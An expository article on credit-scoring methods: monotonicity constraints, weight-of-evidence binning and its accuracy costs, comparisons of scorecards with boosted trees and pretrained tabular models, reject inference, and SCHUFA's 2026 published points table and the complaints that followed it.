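An expected direction is most useful where there are few borrowers to learn from. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained models on the records of 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan. Only 122 training records showed a payment three or more months overdue, so the default rates in that range were very noisy. An additive model, which sums one curve per feature much as a scorecard sums points, followed the noise. It rated people five or six months behind as safer than people two or three months behind. A monotone constraint removed this error, and accuracy on new records was 81.60 per cent, compared with 81.55 without it. (This model used only two features.)

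With all the features and six constraints, accuracy on new records fell from 82.02 to 80.86 per cent, or about 70 extra errors among 6,000 people. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to chance because accuracy on the training records hardly changed. But chance would rarely produce so many extra errors unless the two models disagreed about more than a fifth of the people, so the constraints may have made the model less accurate.

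Wang and Gupta's main argument is ethical. They think it unfair to lower someone's score for paying sooner when everything else is the same, and they turn this into a rule. If f is the score, z is the feature and x is the rest of the record, then

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every positive δ

A monotonic constraint applies to every possible applicant, including kinds that never appear in the data. How a developer can defend it depends on the reason for it. Enough data can refute a constraint that expresses a belief about risk, but if the constraint expresses a principle of fair treatment, data can only show how much it reduces the model's accuracy.

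### Monotone bins with reversed points

In a scorecard, monotone WoE values do not guarantee a monotone score. The points for a bin are 28.9 × slope × WoE, so a negative slope reverses the order of the points. The invented portfolio below shows how this can happen.

| Past late payments | Open loans | Goods | Bads | Odds of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Few | 1,600 | 100 | 16 |
| None | Many | 320 | 10 | 32 |
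| Some | Few | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Some | Many | 800 | 200 | 4 |

Overall, borrowers with few loans have repayment odds of 9, and those with many have odds of 5.3. The WoEs are +0.23 and −0.29, as a lender who distrusts heavy borrowing would expect. But most people with many loans have also paid late. Among people with the same payment record, those with many loans have twice the odds of repayment. Logistic regression fits all four rows exactly with a slope of −1.32 on the loans feature, so the scorecard takes 9 points from people with few loans and gives 11 to people with many.

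The usual remedies are to drop the feature and refit, or to fit with every slope constrained to be zero or more. In this example both give the same scorecard, because the best permitted slope for the loans feature is zero. With more features, constraining the slopes is more convenient, since removing one feature can change the sign of another's slope.

A check for overlap between features will not reliably catch the problem. Poretschkin and Naeven's automated procedure drops features with a variance inflation factor above 10. This factor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features account for. The loans feature has a factor of only 1.6. A developer should therefore look at the signs of the slopes directly. (All those in Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecards are positive.)

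The negative slope was not a mistake, and removing the loans feature lowers the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.695. A lender who keeps the feature gets a more accurate ranking but has to explain why applicants earn points for having more loans.

### How boosted trees keep the order

In boosted trees, the constraint applies to the prediction itself, so no later regression can reverse it. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) illustrates the method with an example in which the output must rise with one feature. The first split on that feature gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The algorithm would have rejected any split with the larger value on the left.

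This check is not enough, because a later split on a different feature could give part of the left side a value of 0.7. LightGBM, a boosting library, therefore used the midpoint, 0.45, as a ceiling for all later values on the left and a floor for all those on the right. This makes every tree monotone, so their sum is monotone too.

The midpoint rule is stricter than it needs to be. Some records on the left have a true value of 0.7, but LightGBM could predict at most 0.45 for them. The next split divides the right side into groups with values of 0.5 and 0.8. Auguste and colleagues' faster method caps the whole left side at the lower value, 0.5. Their slower method compares two groups only if they could contain people who differ in the constrained feature alone. The records with a true value of 0.7 are then compared only with the group at 0.8, so the tree can predict 0.7. In a test on US census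 data, looser bounds and a penalty on early monotone splits reduced the prediction error by up to 1 per cent early in training, but by only about 0.1 per cent at the best stage.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much such constraints reduce predictive performance on credit data. Koklev trained models with and without constraints on the same records, using five public data sets and three boosting libraries. Koklev also tested models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, risk had to rise with income. The table gives the loss of AUROC for XGBoost, as a percentage of the unconstrained value.

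| Data set | Training records | Features constrained | Loss, expected direction | Loss, reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

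The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest data sets. The losses on the German data could be due to chance, since only 300 records were available for testing. The constraints did the most harm on the Polish company data, where they affected the predicted probabilities more than the ranking. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, got worse by about 13 per cent. Koklev suggests that too many constraints on too few records made the model too inflexible.

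The large losses under reversed constraints show that most of the predictive power lay in the expected directions. They are weaker evidence that the expected direction is right for any single feature, because Koklev reversed all the constraints at once. Strong features such as late payments could account for all of the losses, and a wrong direction for a weak feature would go unnoticed.

### When paying later improves the score

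A constraint on each feature separately still allows absurd comparisons between features. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call the missing condition pairwise monotonicity: one more serious delay must raise predicted risk at least as much as one more minor delay. If f is now the predicted risk, the condition is

f(serious, minor + c) ≤ f(serious + c, minor) for every positive c

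The strong version must hold for any starting values of the two counts. Chen and Ye apply it to differences in severity, such as delays of over 60 days versus delays of 30 to 59 days. The weak version need only hold when the two counts start equal, and they apply it to recent versus older late payments. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) defends the recency rule as a form of forgiveness, because old mistakes should not weigh more than new ones.

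Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built scorecard fails even the weak version. These are the points a borrower loses for past delays, compared with having none of that length:

| Length of delay | One delay | Two delays |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 59 days | 22 | 37 |
| 60 to 89 days | 28 | 28 |
| 90 days or more | 41 | 41 |

Two delays of 60 to 89 days lower the score less than two shorter ones. A borrower who has one past delay of 60 to 89 days and is 30 days late on another bill can raise the score by waiting until day 60. The data set counts each delay only at its worst stage, so the new delay then moves from the first row to the second. The borrower regains the 22 points deducted for the shorter delay and loses none for the second long one, which more than doubles the predicted odds of repayment.

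The cause is the rule on minimum bin size. The WoEs imply that only about 5 per cent of borrowers had any delay of 60 to 89 days, so those with two or more such delays were too few to form a separate bin.

Larger samples would not fully fix this, because the last bin for a count is open-ended and a further delay within it does not raise the predicted risk. Under the strong version, a minor delay could then never raise it either. Similarly, Chen and Ye prove that in additive models with smooth curves, if the curve for the serious feature is flat at any point, the curve for the minor one must be flat everywhere.

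One experiment compared four neural networks on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. One was an ordinary network, and the other three were additive networks, which sum separate curves. The first additive network had no constraints and gave more weight to repeated delays of 30 to 59 days than to repeated delays of 60 to 89 days. The second met the weak condition, but its risk total could still fall when a delay lengthened. It gave a borrower with one delay of each length a total of 3.9, which fell to 3.4 if the shortest delay became a second one of 60 to 89 days. The third replaced the three delay curves with one joint function of all three counts and met the strong condition, and its total rose from 3.1 to 3.2 for the same change. AUROC ranged only from 0.795 for the ordinary network to 0.802 for the network that met the strong condition, so the constraints did not visibly reduce predictive performance.

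Chen and Ye trained the constrained networks by penalizing every slope in the wrong direction and increasing the penalty until the violations disappeared. The program checks slopes on a grid of points, so for continuous features the method cannot guarantee the required direction between those points. The bounds in boosted trees guarantee this, but only for single features.

A scorecard can avoid the problem without a joint function if the developer counts delays cumulatively: those of at least 30 days, at least 60 and at least 90. A delay that grows from 30 to 60 days then stays in the first count and enters the second. As long as points never rise with any of the three counts, a borrower can't gain points by paying later, even with open-ended bins. But the three counts overlap heavily, so the developer has to check for negative slopes.

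Chen and Ye warn that borrowers might delay payment to gain points. They present no evidence that anyone does, and a borrower would need to know the points table to try it. But the ranking is unfair even if nobody exploits it.

### Peaks, valleys and ratios

Some features have no single correct direction. In Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built scorecard, people with no mortgage or other property loan lose 3 points, those with one or two gain 3, those with three lose 1 and those with four or more lose 8. The researchers expected risk to rise with the number of loans but exempted zero, because people who have never had a loan may have little repayment history. Without the exemption, an algorithm would have had to merge the first two groups, which would have given the riskier group too many points and the safer group too few.

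A change of direction like this is worth keeping if there is a good reason for it and it appears again in held-out records. Koklev recommends leaving features such as age unconstrained, since risk may be high at both ends of the range. Koklev also recommends plotting an unconstrained model's predictions before choosing any direction. A feature can also be favourable for some applicants and unfavourable for others, so no single direction is right for all of them.

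Ratios pose a different difficulty because either the numerator or the denominator can change. Suppose a borrower has two cards, with limits of 4,000 and 6,000, and owes 2,000 on the first and nothing on the second. Utilisation is 20 per cent, which earns 16 points in the hand-built scorecard. If the borrower closes the second card, utilisation rises to 50 per cent and the 16 points are lost, although the debt is the same. The scorecard treats this borrower like someone who reached 50 per cent by borrowing more. If the lender thinks the two cases differ, it could enter balance and limit as separate features, each with its own direction.

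A ratio can reverse its meaning when one part is negative. For the Polish companies, Koklev required risk to fall as operating profit divided by financial expenses rose. A company with an operating loss of 10 and financial expenses of 5 has a ratio of −2. If its expenses grow to 20, the ratio rises to −0.5, and the constraint prevents the model from treating this as an increase in risk. Many failing companies make losses, so this may partly explain why constraints hurt performance so much in that data set.

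### The reward for leaving income blank

The monotone constraint does not apply to the bin for missing values. In the income table, this bin has a WoE of +0.21, higher than the WoE for any stated income up to 7,059. An applicant who earns 2,500 a month would therefore score higher by leaving the field blank. The gain is 5 points in the hand-built scorecard and 8 in the automated one, which raises the predicted odds of repayment by 19 and 32 per cent respectively.

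The missing bin's WoE of +0.21 comes from past applicants who left the income field blank, for reasons the data set does not record. Some may have been existing customers whose income the lender already knew. Suppose applicants who earn up to 4,000 learned to leave the field blank on purpose, and those who did so were as risky as the rest of that income group. Once about two in five people in the group had switched, the default rate in the missing bin would reach the population average and its true WoE would be zero. The scorecard would keep awarding the old points until the lender noticed.

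The lender could give the missing bin no more points than the lowest-scoring stated income. That would remove the incentive to withhold income, but it would underrate the fifth of borrowers in this data set who have no recorded income. Capping the bin at zero points would be less severe, but anyone earning up to 5,000 would still gain by withholding the figure. Requiring and verifying income would prevent applicants from leaving it blank, but it would take more work and might reduce applications. Missing incomes need the same attention in boosted trees, because forcing risk to rise or fall steadily with income does not determine how the model scores a missing value.

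### Prediction and cause

A monotone points table is evidence that past borrowers with a higher value on a feature repaid more often than others with the same record on the remaining features. Applicants may wrongly read it as advice that raising the value will make them more likely to repay. The applicant who leaves income blank, for example, gains points without becoming more likely to repay.

Koklev bases some constraints explicitly on correlation. For the Taiwanese credit card data, Koklev required predicted risk to rise with the numerical code for marital status, because single people and those in the "other" category default more often than married people. That difference in averages isn't evidence that marrying would make a particular person more likely to repay. Marital status also has no natural order, so the constraint depends on an arbitrary numbering of the categories.

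Even for prediction, the constraint holds only while the other features stay fixed, and in practice features are correlated. In the invented portfolio, the scorecard with the negative slope gives people with many loans 20 points more than otherwise identical people with few. People with many loans still have a lower average score, because more of them have paid late. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Wang and Gupta point out that, for the same reason, a monotone constraint cannot guarantee a higher average score for a group it is meant to favour.

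To advise applicants on how to reduce their risk, a lender would need evidence of how changes in a person's circumstances or behavior affect that risk. For example, it could randomly raise some customers' credit limits and compare their later defaults with those of other customers. A record of past repayments, however large, does not provide this evidence by itself.

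## How much accuracy and stability do bins cost or add?

A scorecard gives all borrowers in a bin the same points for that variable, while borrowers with nearly identical values on either side of a bin edge can get different points. Medical statisticians have objected to both effects for decades, mostly in models that predict illness from measurements such as age or blood pressure, and they advise keeping such measurements continuous. Scorecard builders still use bins, and some of their reasons are stronger than others.

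### Information lost inside a bin

Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, measured how much accuracy binning loses on British medical records. They predicted hip fractures in women from age, body mass index and a few yes-or-no predictors. For each of several sample sizes, they drew 200 samples of English patients, built models in different ways and tested them on 61,563 women in Scotland. They scored the models with the c-index, which extends the AUROC to events that happen at different times.

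| Treatment of age and body mass index | 25 fractures, same records | 25 fractures, new records | 2,000 fractures, new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.902 | 0.868 | 0.888 |
| Smooth curve (spline) | 0.904 | 0.866 | 0.888 |
| Five equal groups | 0.898 | 0.849 | 0.875 |
| Three equal groups | 0.856 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| Two groups, cut at the median | 0.799 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
| Two groups, "optimal" cut | 0.857 | 0.763 | 0.772 |

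The loss was about 0.10 with two groups and about 0.013 with five. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers grouped only age, in five-year bands.

A short calculation gives the same pattern for a feature with a bell-shaped distribution and a weak, straight-line effect on the log odds. Splitting the feature into equal-sized groups keeps a share of its information equal to the share of its variance that lies between groups. This share is 64 per cent for two groups, 79 for three, 90 for five and 96 for ten. The 36 per cent lost with two groups is close to the figure in *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer*, which equates a two-way split with discarding a third of the data.

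The income table behaves similarly. Merging its six income ranges into the best three keeps 94 per cent of the IV, and merging them into the best two keeps 83 per cent. (The table cannot show what the six ranges had already lost.)

Much of the medical criticism concerns cruder binning than lenders use. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* covers 118 studies. In 67 of them, the researchers categorised at least one continuous predictor, and 40 of the 67 used just two groups. Lenders usually use five or more bins and have far more records.

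Bins can also distort the weights of other features. In a bin of borrowers who use 30 to 60 per cent of their credit limits, those near 60 are probably riskier. If they also tend to earn less, the regression will attribute some of the risk from higher utilisation to lower income. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* describes a related error, in which two categorised features seem to interact although the original measurements do not.

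### Jumps at the edges

In the automated scorecard of Poretschkin and Naeven, a borrower who was never 30 to 59 days late earns 8 points, and one who was late once loses 13. Every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, so this 21-point drop divides them by 2.07. The jump is large, but it reflects a real event, because late payments are counted in whole numbers.

Utilisation is different because it varies continuously. The next table compares the two scorecards at selected values.

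| Utilisation | Points, automated | Points, hand-built |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 23 | 16 |
| 29% | 13 | 16 |
| 31% | 5 | 0 |
| 49% | 1 | 0 |
| 51% | −12 | 0 |
| 59% | −12 | 0 |
| 61% | −12 | −15 |
| 84% | −12 | −15 |

Suppose a borrower has a credit limit of 10,000 and owes 3,000. One more unit of debt lowers the score by 16 points in the hand-built scorecard, which divides the predicted odds of repayment by 1.7, but doesn't change the score in the automated one. At a debt of 5,000, one more unit lowers the automated score by 13 points and leaves the hand-built score unchanged. Both scorecards come from the same 105,000 borrowers, so the location of the jumps depends more on the binning than on the borrowers.

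A smooth model would avoid the jumps in score that occur at bin edges, but a lender that approves everyone above a fixed score would still turn a small difference in score into a yes or a no. Narrower bins make the jumps smaller but the WoEs noisier.

### Cuts and weights learned from the same outcomes

A search for the best cut point can fit chance patterns. In the hip fracture study, the "optimal" cut scored 0.857 on the 25 fractures used to find it, against 0.799 for the median cut, but it did no better than the median cut on new patients. According to *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, picking the cut with the smallest p-value also raises the rate of false findings from the nominal 5 per cent to around 40 per cent.

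WoE also causes target leakage, because each borrower's outcome helps set the WoE of their own bin, which the regression then uses to predict that same outcome. When a regression on a single WoE feature is fitted to the records used to compute the WoE, its slope is exactly 1, even if the feature is pure noise and the right slope for new borrowers is 0.

For new borrowers, the best slope is roughly

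true IV / (true IV + (number of bins − 1) × (1/goods + 1/bads))

where the second term in the denominator is the IV that arises by luck. For the income table the result is 0.99, so leakage is harmless there. A lender with a hundredth of the borrowers, including 70 bads, should use a slope of about 0.44. The regression would still report 1, and a scorecard based on income alone would spread the log odds more than twice as widely as it should.

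The developer can fix this by splitting the records into parts, computing each borrower's WoE from the other parts, and fitting the slopes to those values. The developer must also repeat the search for cut points each time, or a borrower's own outcome will still affect their WoE through the choice of cuts. Testing on held-out records, as Poretschkin and Naeven did, measures accuracy fairly but does not correct the slopes.

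### The case for bins

Poretschkin and Naeven describe data preparation for scorecards as aiming more at robustness and stability than at predictive performance. Bins, for example, limit the effect of outliers. If a clerk types an income of 2,500 as 25,000, the hand-built scorecard gives 8 points too many. With a single slope on raw income, the error would grow with the size of the slip. Even *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, which lists many objections to categorising, cites an argument for grouping when the aim is accurate prediction at very low or very high values. But capping extreme values before fitting a smooth curve protects against typing errors just as well.

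Filling in missing values with the median, a common shortcut, can hide differences in default risk. The median income is about 5,400. Around 7 per cent of borrowers with incomes near that level defaulted, compared with 5.5 per cent of those who left the field blank. A separate bin for missing incomes captures this difference, but so does a regression with a yes-or-no feature for "income missing", which does not require binning the stated incomes.

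Binning does not generally help in small samples. With 25 fractures, the model with five groups, which needed more coefficients, lost 0.049 when it moved from its own records to new ones, while the straight line lost 0.034. A scorecard has only one slope per feature, but every bin's WoE must still be estimated from the data. For the top income bin, the standard error of the WoE is 1.2 points at a slope of 1. With a hundredth of the borrowers it would be 12 points, almost as large as the bin's own score of 13 points. Merging bins reduces this noise, and so does using a straight line or a smooth curve with few coefficients.

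The remaining argument concerns drift, the change in borrowers and their behaviour over time. Lenders commonly track it with the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = the sum over bins of (later share − earlier share) × ln(later share / earlier share)

Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this is the IV formula, except that it compares the population at two dates instead of comparing goods with bads. They call a population stable if the value is below 0.02, moderately changed if it is up to 0.10, and significantly changed if it is higher.

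The population stability index (PSI) can miss a change that matters. Suppose inflation lifts a fifth of the borrowers in each income range into the next one. About 13 per cent of all borrowers are then in a different bin, but the PSI is only 0.011, because arrivals replace most of the departures. If prices rose as fast as incomes, most of those who moved gained points without becoming safer.

Bins do not prevent this kind of drift. A small rise in income leaves most borrowers' scores unchanged but moves a few borrowers across a bin edge, which changes their scores by a full step. The average change across the population is about the same as with a smooth curve through the same WoEs. The practical benefit of bins is in monitoring, because a lender can compare each bin's recent default rate with the rate used to set its points and see which scorecard rows are out of date. To find out whether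 binned models also stay accurate for longer, researchers would have to train competing models on old loans and test them on later ones.

### The two Give Me Some Credit scorecards

Poretschkin and Naeven built their two scorecards to study how EU law classifies them, but comparing the scorecards is also a small experiment on binning. Both use the same training records, binning rules and points scale, and the researchers tested them on the same 45,000 held-out records.

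| | Automated | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|
| Cut points | Decision tree that minimises entropy | Equal-frequency bins, redrawn by hand to raise IV |
| Choice of features | Stepwise, by gain in average precision | IV of at least 0.02 and an explainable pattern |
| Shared features | Utilisation, income, three counts of late payments | The same five |
| Sixth feature | Debt ratio | Number of property loans |
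| Bins in total | 31 | 22 |
| AUROC | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |

Average precision measures how well a model concentrates bads at the risky end of its ranking. Precision is the share of bads among the borrowers a lender flags as risky, and average precision averages that share as the lender moves down the ranking from the riskiest borrower. A random ranking would score about 0.067, the default rate, so both scorecards score more than five times as high.

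The automated procedure added a feature only if it raised average precision by at least 0.002, which may explain why its lead is clearer on that measure. The AUROC gap is tiny, at 0.0015. With about 3,000 bads in the test records, each AUROC has a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 0.009 either way, though the margin for the gap is narrower because both scorecards were tested on the same borrowers. Utilisation has ten bins in one scorecard and five in the other, and the extra bins made little visible difference to the overall ranking.

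### Scorecards against learned models

The broadest recent comparison is *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, by Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026). They tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets, which ranged from 1,000 to 532,428 records and had default rates from 6.7 to 40 per cent. They used five-fold cross-validation, with 20 tuning trials per fold for models with adjustable settings.

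The strongest methods were pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks trained on many tables, most of them artificial. Such a model takes a lender's past records as context and predicts new applicants' outcomes without being fitted to that lender's data. The table gives average AUROCs for two of these models, the best boosted-tree method (CatBoost) and logistic regression. The last three columns come from side experiments on nine and six of the larger data sets, in which the researchers removed records or defaults.

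| Model | All 14 data sets | Only 750 records | 15% defaults | 0.25% defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.783 | 0.718 |
| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 0.760 | 0.693 | 0.778 | 0.715 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.683 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.716 | 0.689 |

Logistic regression trailed CatBoost by 0.035 and TabPFN-3 by 0.050. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites similar gaps from a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers, in which combinations of models gained 0.03 to 0.05. Boosted trees lost almost all of their lead when there were few records, and did worse than logistic regression when defaults were very rare.

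Results varied a lot between data sets, which the averages don't show. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 data sets, but a test based on each model's rank did not distinguish CatBoost from logistic regression. The researchers estimated a 43 per cent probability that the difference between TabPFN-3 and CatBoost was negligible in practice, meaning less than 0.01.

The models ranked differently on the accuracy of their predicted probabilities. Logistic regression's average predicted default rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual rate. TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate by 1.4 points on average and underestimated it on every data set, while CatBoost overestimated it by 1.3 points on average. Lenders can correct such errors by recalibrating the probabilities, but a lender who used TabPFN-3's raw output to set reserves would have set aside too little.

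Baesens and colleagues' logistic regression used no bins, so the gap of 0.035 does not measure how much accuracy binning loses. The regression fitted one slope per numerical feature and filled missing numbers with the median. A WoE scorecard can follow a curved relationship and treat missing values separately, so it should often do better than this baseline. *Large-Scale Benchmarking of Classifiers*, an online textbook, warns that many published results exaggerate the lead of boosted trees because the models were tuned unequally. Here the tuning trials were equal, but nobody prepared the features for logistic regression as a scorecard developer would.

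Smaller studies come closer to isolating the effect of binning. Sudjianto and Burakov compared three models on a single credit data set: a regression on WoE, a regression with a free coefficient for every bin, and constrained boosted trees. All three had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.84. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used Lending Club loans to test an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that uses boosting to learn a curve for each feature. With only ten features, this model and a hybrid of trees and logistic regression each performed about as well as boosted trees that used all the features. In Chen and Ye's experiment on the Give Me Some Credit data, additive neural networks matched an ordinary neural network.

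These results suggest that sensible bins reduce accuracy only slightly where features act mostly independently, and that a larger gap points to interactions between features. The evidence is thin because each study used one data set. A direct test would add a carefully binned scorecard and an additive model to the large benchmark and run both on all 14 of its data sets.

### What a small gap means for approvals and losses

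To see how such gaps affect lending, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 applicants would default if given a loan, and that the scores of goods and of bads follow bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines how many bads remain among the safest applicants. The last column shows how many applicants the lender could approve while keeping the default rate at 6.95 per cent, the rate that logistic regression achieves with 8,000 approvals.

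| Model with this AUROC | AUROC | Defaults among 8,000 approved | Approvals at a 6.95% default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7147 | 556 | 8,000 |
| CatBoost | 0.7496 | 505 | 8,540 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.7644 | 483 | 8,710 |

A gain of 0.035 therefore prevents 51 defaults, or 9 per cent of the total, without reducing lending. If a default costs the lender 5,000 and a repaid loan earns 500, the gain is worth about 280,000, or 35 per approved loan. By the same method, the gap between Poretschkin and Naeven's two scorecards amounts to 3 defaults out of 336.

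The bell curves are a simplification. AUROC also averages over every possible approval threshold, while a lender uses only one or a few. Two models with the same AUROC can perform differently at the lender's threshold, and a model with a lower AUROC can perform better there. A lender should therefore count the defaults under each model at its own approval rate before paying for a more complex one.

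### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

The 540 extra approvals in the CatBoost row include people the existing scorecard would refuse. A lender has no repayment record for them because it never lent to them. Baesens and colleagues list this selective observation among the reasons a model may not suit a particular lender's data.

The missing outcomes of refused applicants can badly distort a comparison between models. Suppose the lender used the logistic regression above to refuse the riskiest 2,000 applicants. The model's AUROC falls from 0.715 among all applicants to 0.654 among the 8,000 accepted, because the refusals removed the applicants it most clearly identified as risky. Suppose a second model also has an AUROC of 0.715 among all applicants, but its scores are unrelated to the first model's, both among goods and among bads. Its AUROC stays at 0.715 among the accepted borrowers,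 so it appears to lead by 0.06, more than the gap between logistic regression and TabPFN-3, although the two models are equally good. Real competing models share much of their evidence, so the bias is usually smaller, but it favours whichever model differs more from the one that made the past decisions.

Selection also affects the WoEs. A lender that considers low incomes risky will accept low-income applicants only if the rest of their record is strong. The default rate among those accepted then understates the risk of low-income applicants in general, and the next scorecard will give low incomes too many points.

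Developers try to fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid. The estimates depend on assumptions that developers cannot confirm from the accepted loans. Lending to a random sample of refused applicants gives real evidence but costs money. In the example, 444 of the 2,000 refused applicants would default, so a trial of 100 loans would produce about 22 defaults and, at the same costs and earnings as before, a loss of about 71,000. The trial's estimate of the refused group's default rate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the lender would need a larger trial, or several, to choose between two models with similar AUROCs.

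## What can applicants and auditors learn from a published points table?

Credit bureaus have mostly kept their scoring formulas to themselves, so applicants could receive a score without seeing any of the table rows behind it. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, launched a score that people can recalculate by adding up published points. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a complaints study by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. The launch is therefore a large practical test of how much a points table helps the people it scores.

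### From 250 data points to twelve criteria

SCHUFA's previous scores dated from 2016 and were given as percentages. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that they used about 250 data points. SCHUFA calculated six versions for different industries and showed consumers a separate score, so applicants and lenders saw different numbers. SCHUFA describes the reform as voluntary, but Huertas reports that commentators believe EU court rulings on credit scores had made more openness unavoidable.

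The new score runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* lists the twelve criteria, which do not include income or savings. One covers past payment defaults. Four measure the age of the oldest bank contract, the oldest credit card, the current address and the most recent credit line. Two count recent inquiries, one for current accounts and credit cards and one for businesses outside banking. The others are recent instalment loans, the longest remaining loan term, credit status, a mortgage and an identity check.

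SCHUFA gives these points for the oldest credit card, counting only cards with a credit limit:

| Oldest credit card | Points |
|---|---|
| No credit card | 24 |
| Under six months | 0 |
| From six months | 14 |
| From one year to five years, rising annually | 23 to 59 |
| From ten years | 74 |
| From fifteen years | 81 |

SCHUFA explains the points by saying that a card lets people prove over time that they can handle a payment obligation, while someone without a card poses no credit risk of this kind. The table is laid out like a scorecard, but the explanation includes no WoE, headcount or default rate, so it provides no basis for assuming that SCHUFA used WoE to set the points.

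### What an applicant can work out

Few applicants would guess how this table scores a first credit card. Taking one out lowers the applicant's score by 24 points for six months. The applicant then gets 14 points for the card and, after a year, 23, which is still one point less than for having no card. The score rises above its no-card level only at the next annual step.

Applying can also lower an applicant's score. SCHUFA awards 117 points to people with no inquiries or transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past twelve months, and none to people with three or more. Several inquiries or transactions within 28 days count as one, so an applicant who approaches three banks in that time has only one inquiry counted, but would get none of the 117 points if the same applications were spread over half a year.

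The published ranges also allow a comparison between criteria. Huertas gives the points for payment history as 264 for a clean record and 100 immediately after someone settles a default, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. The gap is 164 points at most. Under a separate criterion, SCHUFA awards 99 points to people with no more than one inquiry from outside banking in a year and none to people with four or more. Someone with a perfect payment record but many inquiries of both kinds can thus lose 216 points, more than an otherwise identical person who has just settled a default. (SCHUFA calculates no score at all while a default remains unsettled.)

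Readers may think this ranking is wrong, or may want to see the default rates that justify it. Because the points are published, they can notice the ranking and argue about it. With 250 data points and undisclosed weights, nobody outside SCHUFA could have done so.

Applicants can use the points without doing this arithmetic. Before the launch, IamExpat's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026* described a planned "data cockpit" in each person's online account that would show how a new instalment loan or a cancelled credit card might change the score.

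### From points to a loan decision

To convert the 24 points for having no credit card into a difference in predicted risk, an applicant would need to know how many points double the odds on SCHUFA's scale. SCHUFA dropped percentages for clarity, and adding points is certainly easier than interpreting a probability. But applicants can't tell from the points alone whether a 20-point loss means a large change in risk or hardly any.

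The score alone also does not decide the application. SCHUFA says its score is only part of the data banks use in a credit check. To predict the outcome, the applicant would also need to know the lender's model, its cut-off and the other data it uses.

Many lenders do not use the new score yet. SCHUFA reports that about 25 per cent of the companies that used its industry scores have adopted it, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected adoption to reach about 50 per cent of these companies, and 25 of the 100 largest customers, by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and obtain approval before they switch, so SCHUFA will keep the old scores available until the end of 2028. In the meantime, an applicant who correctly adds up the points for all twelve criteria may get a score that their lender does not use.

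### Complaints about the new score

vzbv examined detailed case descriptions from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Advisers write such descriptions for particularly striking cases, and vzbv warns that nobody can infer from them how common a problem is, either among people who seek advice or in the population. The study is useful for identifying kinds of difficulty, and the kinds differ in what would resolve them.

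Some people did not know what had changed their score. One person's rating had improved under the old system and collapsed a day later under the new one. Others, whose ratings fell from "outstanding" to "acceptable", asked SCHUFA why but received only general remarks about the procedure. According to SCHUFA figures that Huertas cites, 83 per cent of consumers stay in the same score class under the new system, 9 per cent move up and 8 per cent move down. If everyone in SCHUFA's files had a score, more than five million people would move down.

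Publishing the new points cannot fully explain such a drop, because tracing the difference between two scores requires both formulas, and the old one had far more inputs. SCHUFA generally answers that old and new scores are not comparable. This is correct, since a former 98.5 per cent does not correspond to 985 points, but it does not explain which facts now count for less. A side-by-side list of the main reasons for each person's change would have explained this better than a table that covers only the new system.

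Other people understood the rule but rejected it. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another objected that the credit card criterion seemed to reward living on credit for as long as possible. Several thought it unfair to lose points for switching to a cheaper bank account, electricity tariff or mobile contract. A person with more than 300,000 euros in liquid assets and no debts felt harmed by a score of 695. Savings are not on the list of criteria, which explains this score, but the list doesn't explain why a measure of creditworthiness should leave them out.

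To accept a rule, people may also need evidence that it predicts repayment and a reason to think it fair to use that evidence. The evidence could be the default rates of people who moved recently and people who did not, with the other criteria held equal. SCHUFA plausibly explains the credit card criterion as a matter of trust that builds up over time, but its explanation includes no figures to test this. With better figures, the person who asked about the flat might accept that moving predicts default, but could still question whether a lender should count it against someone who moved for a job.

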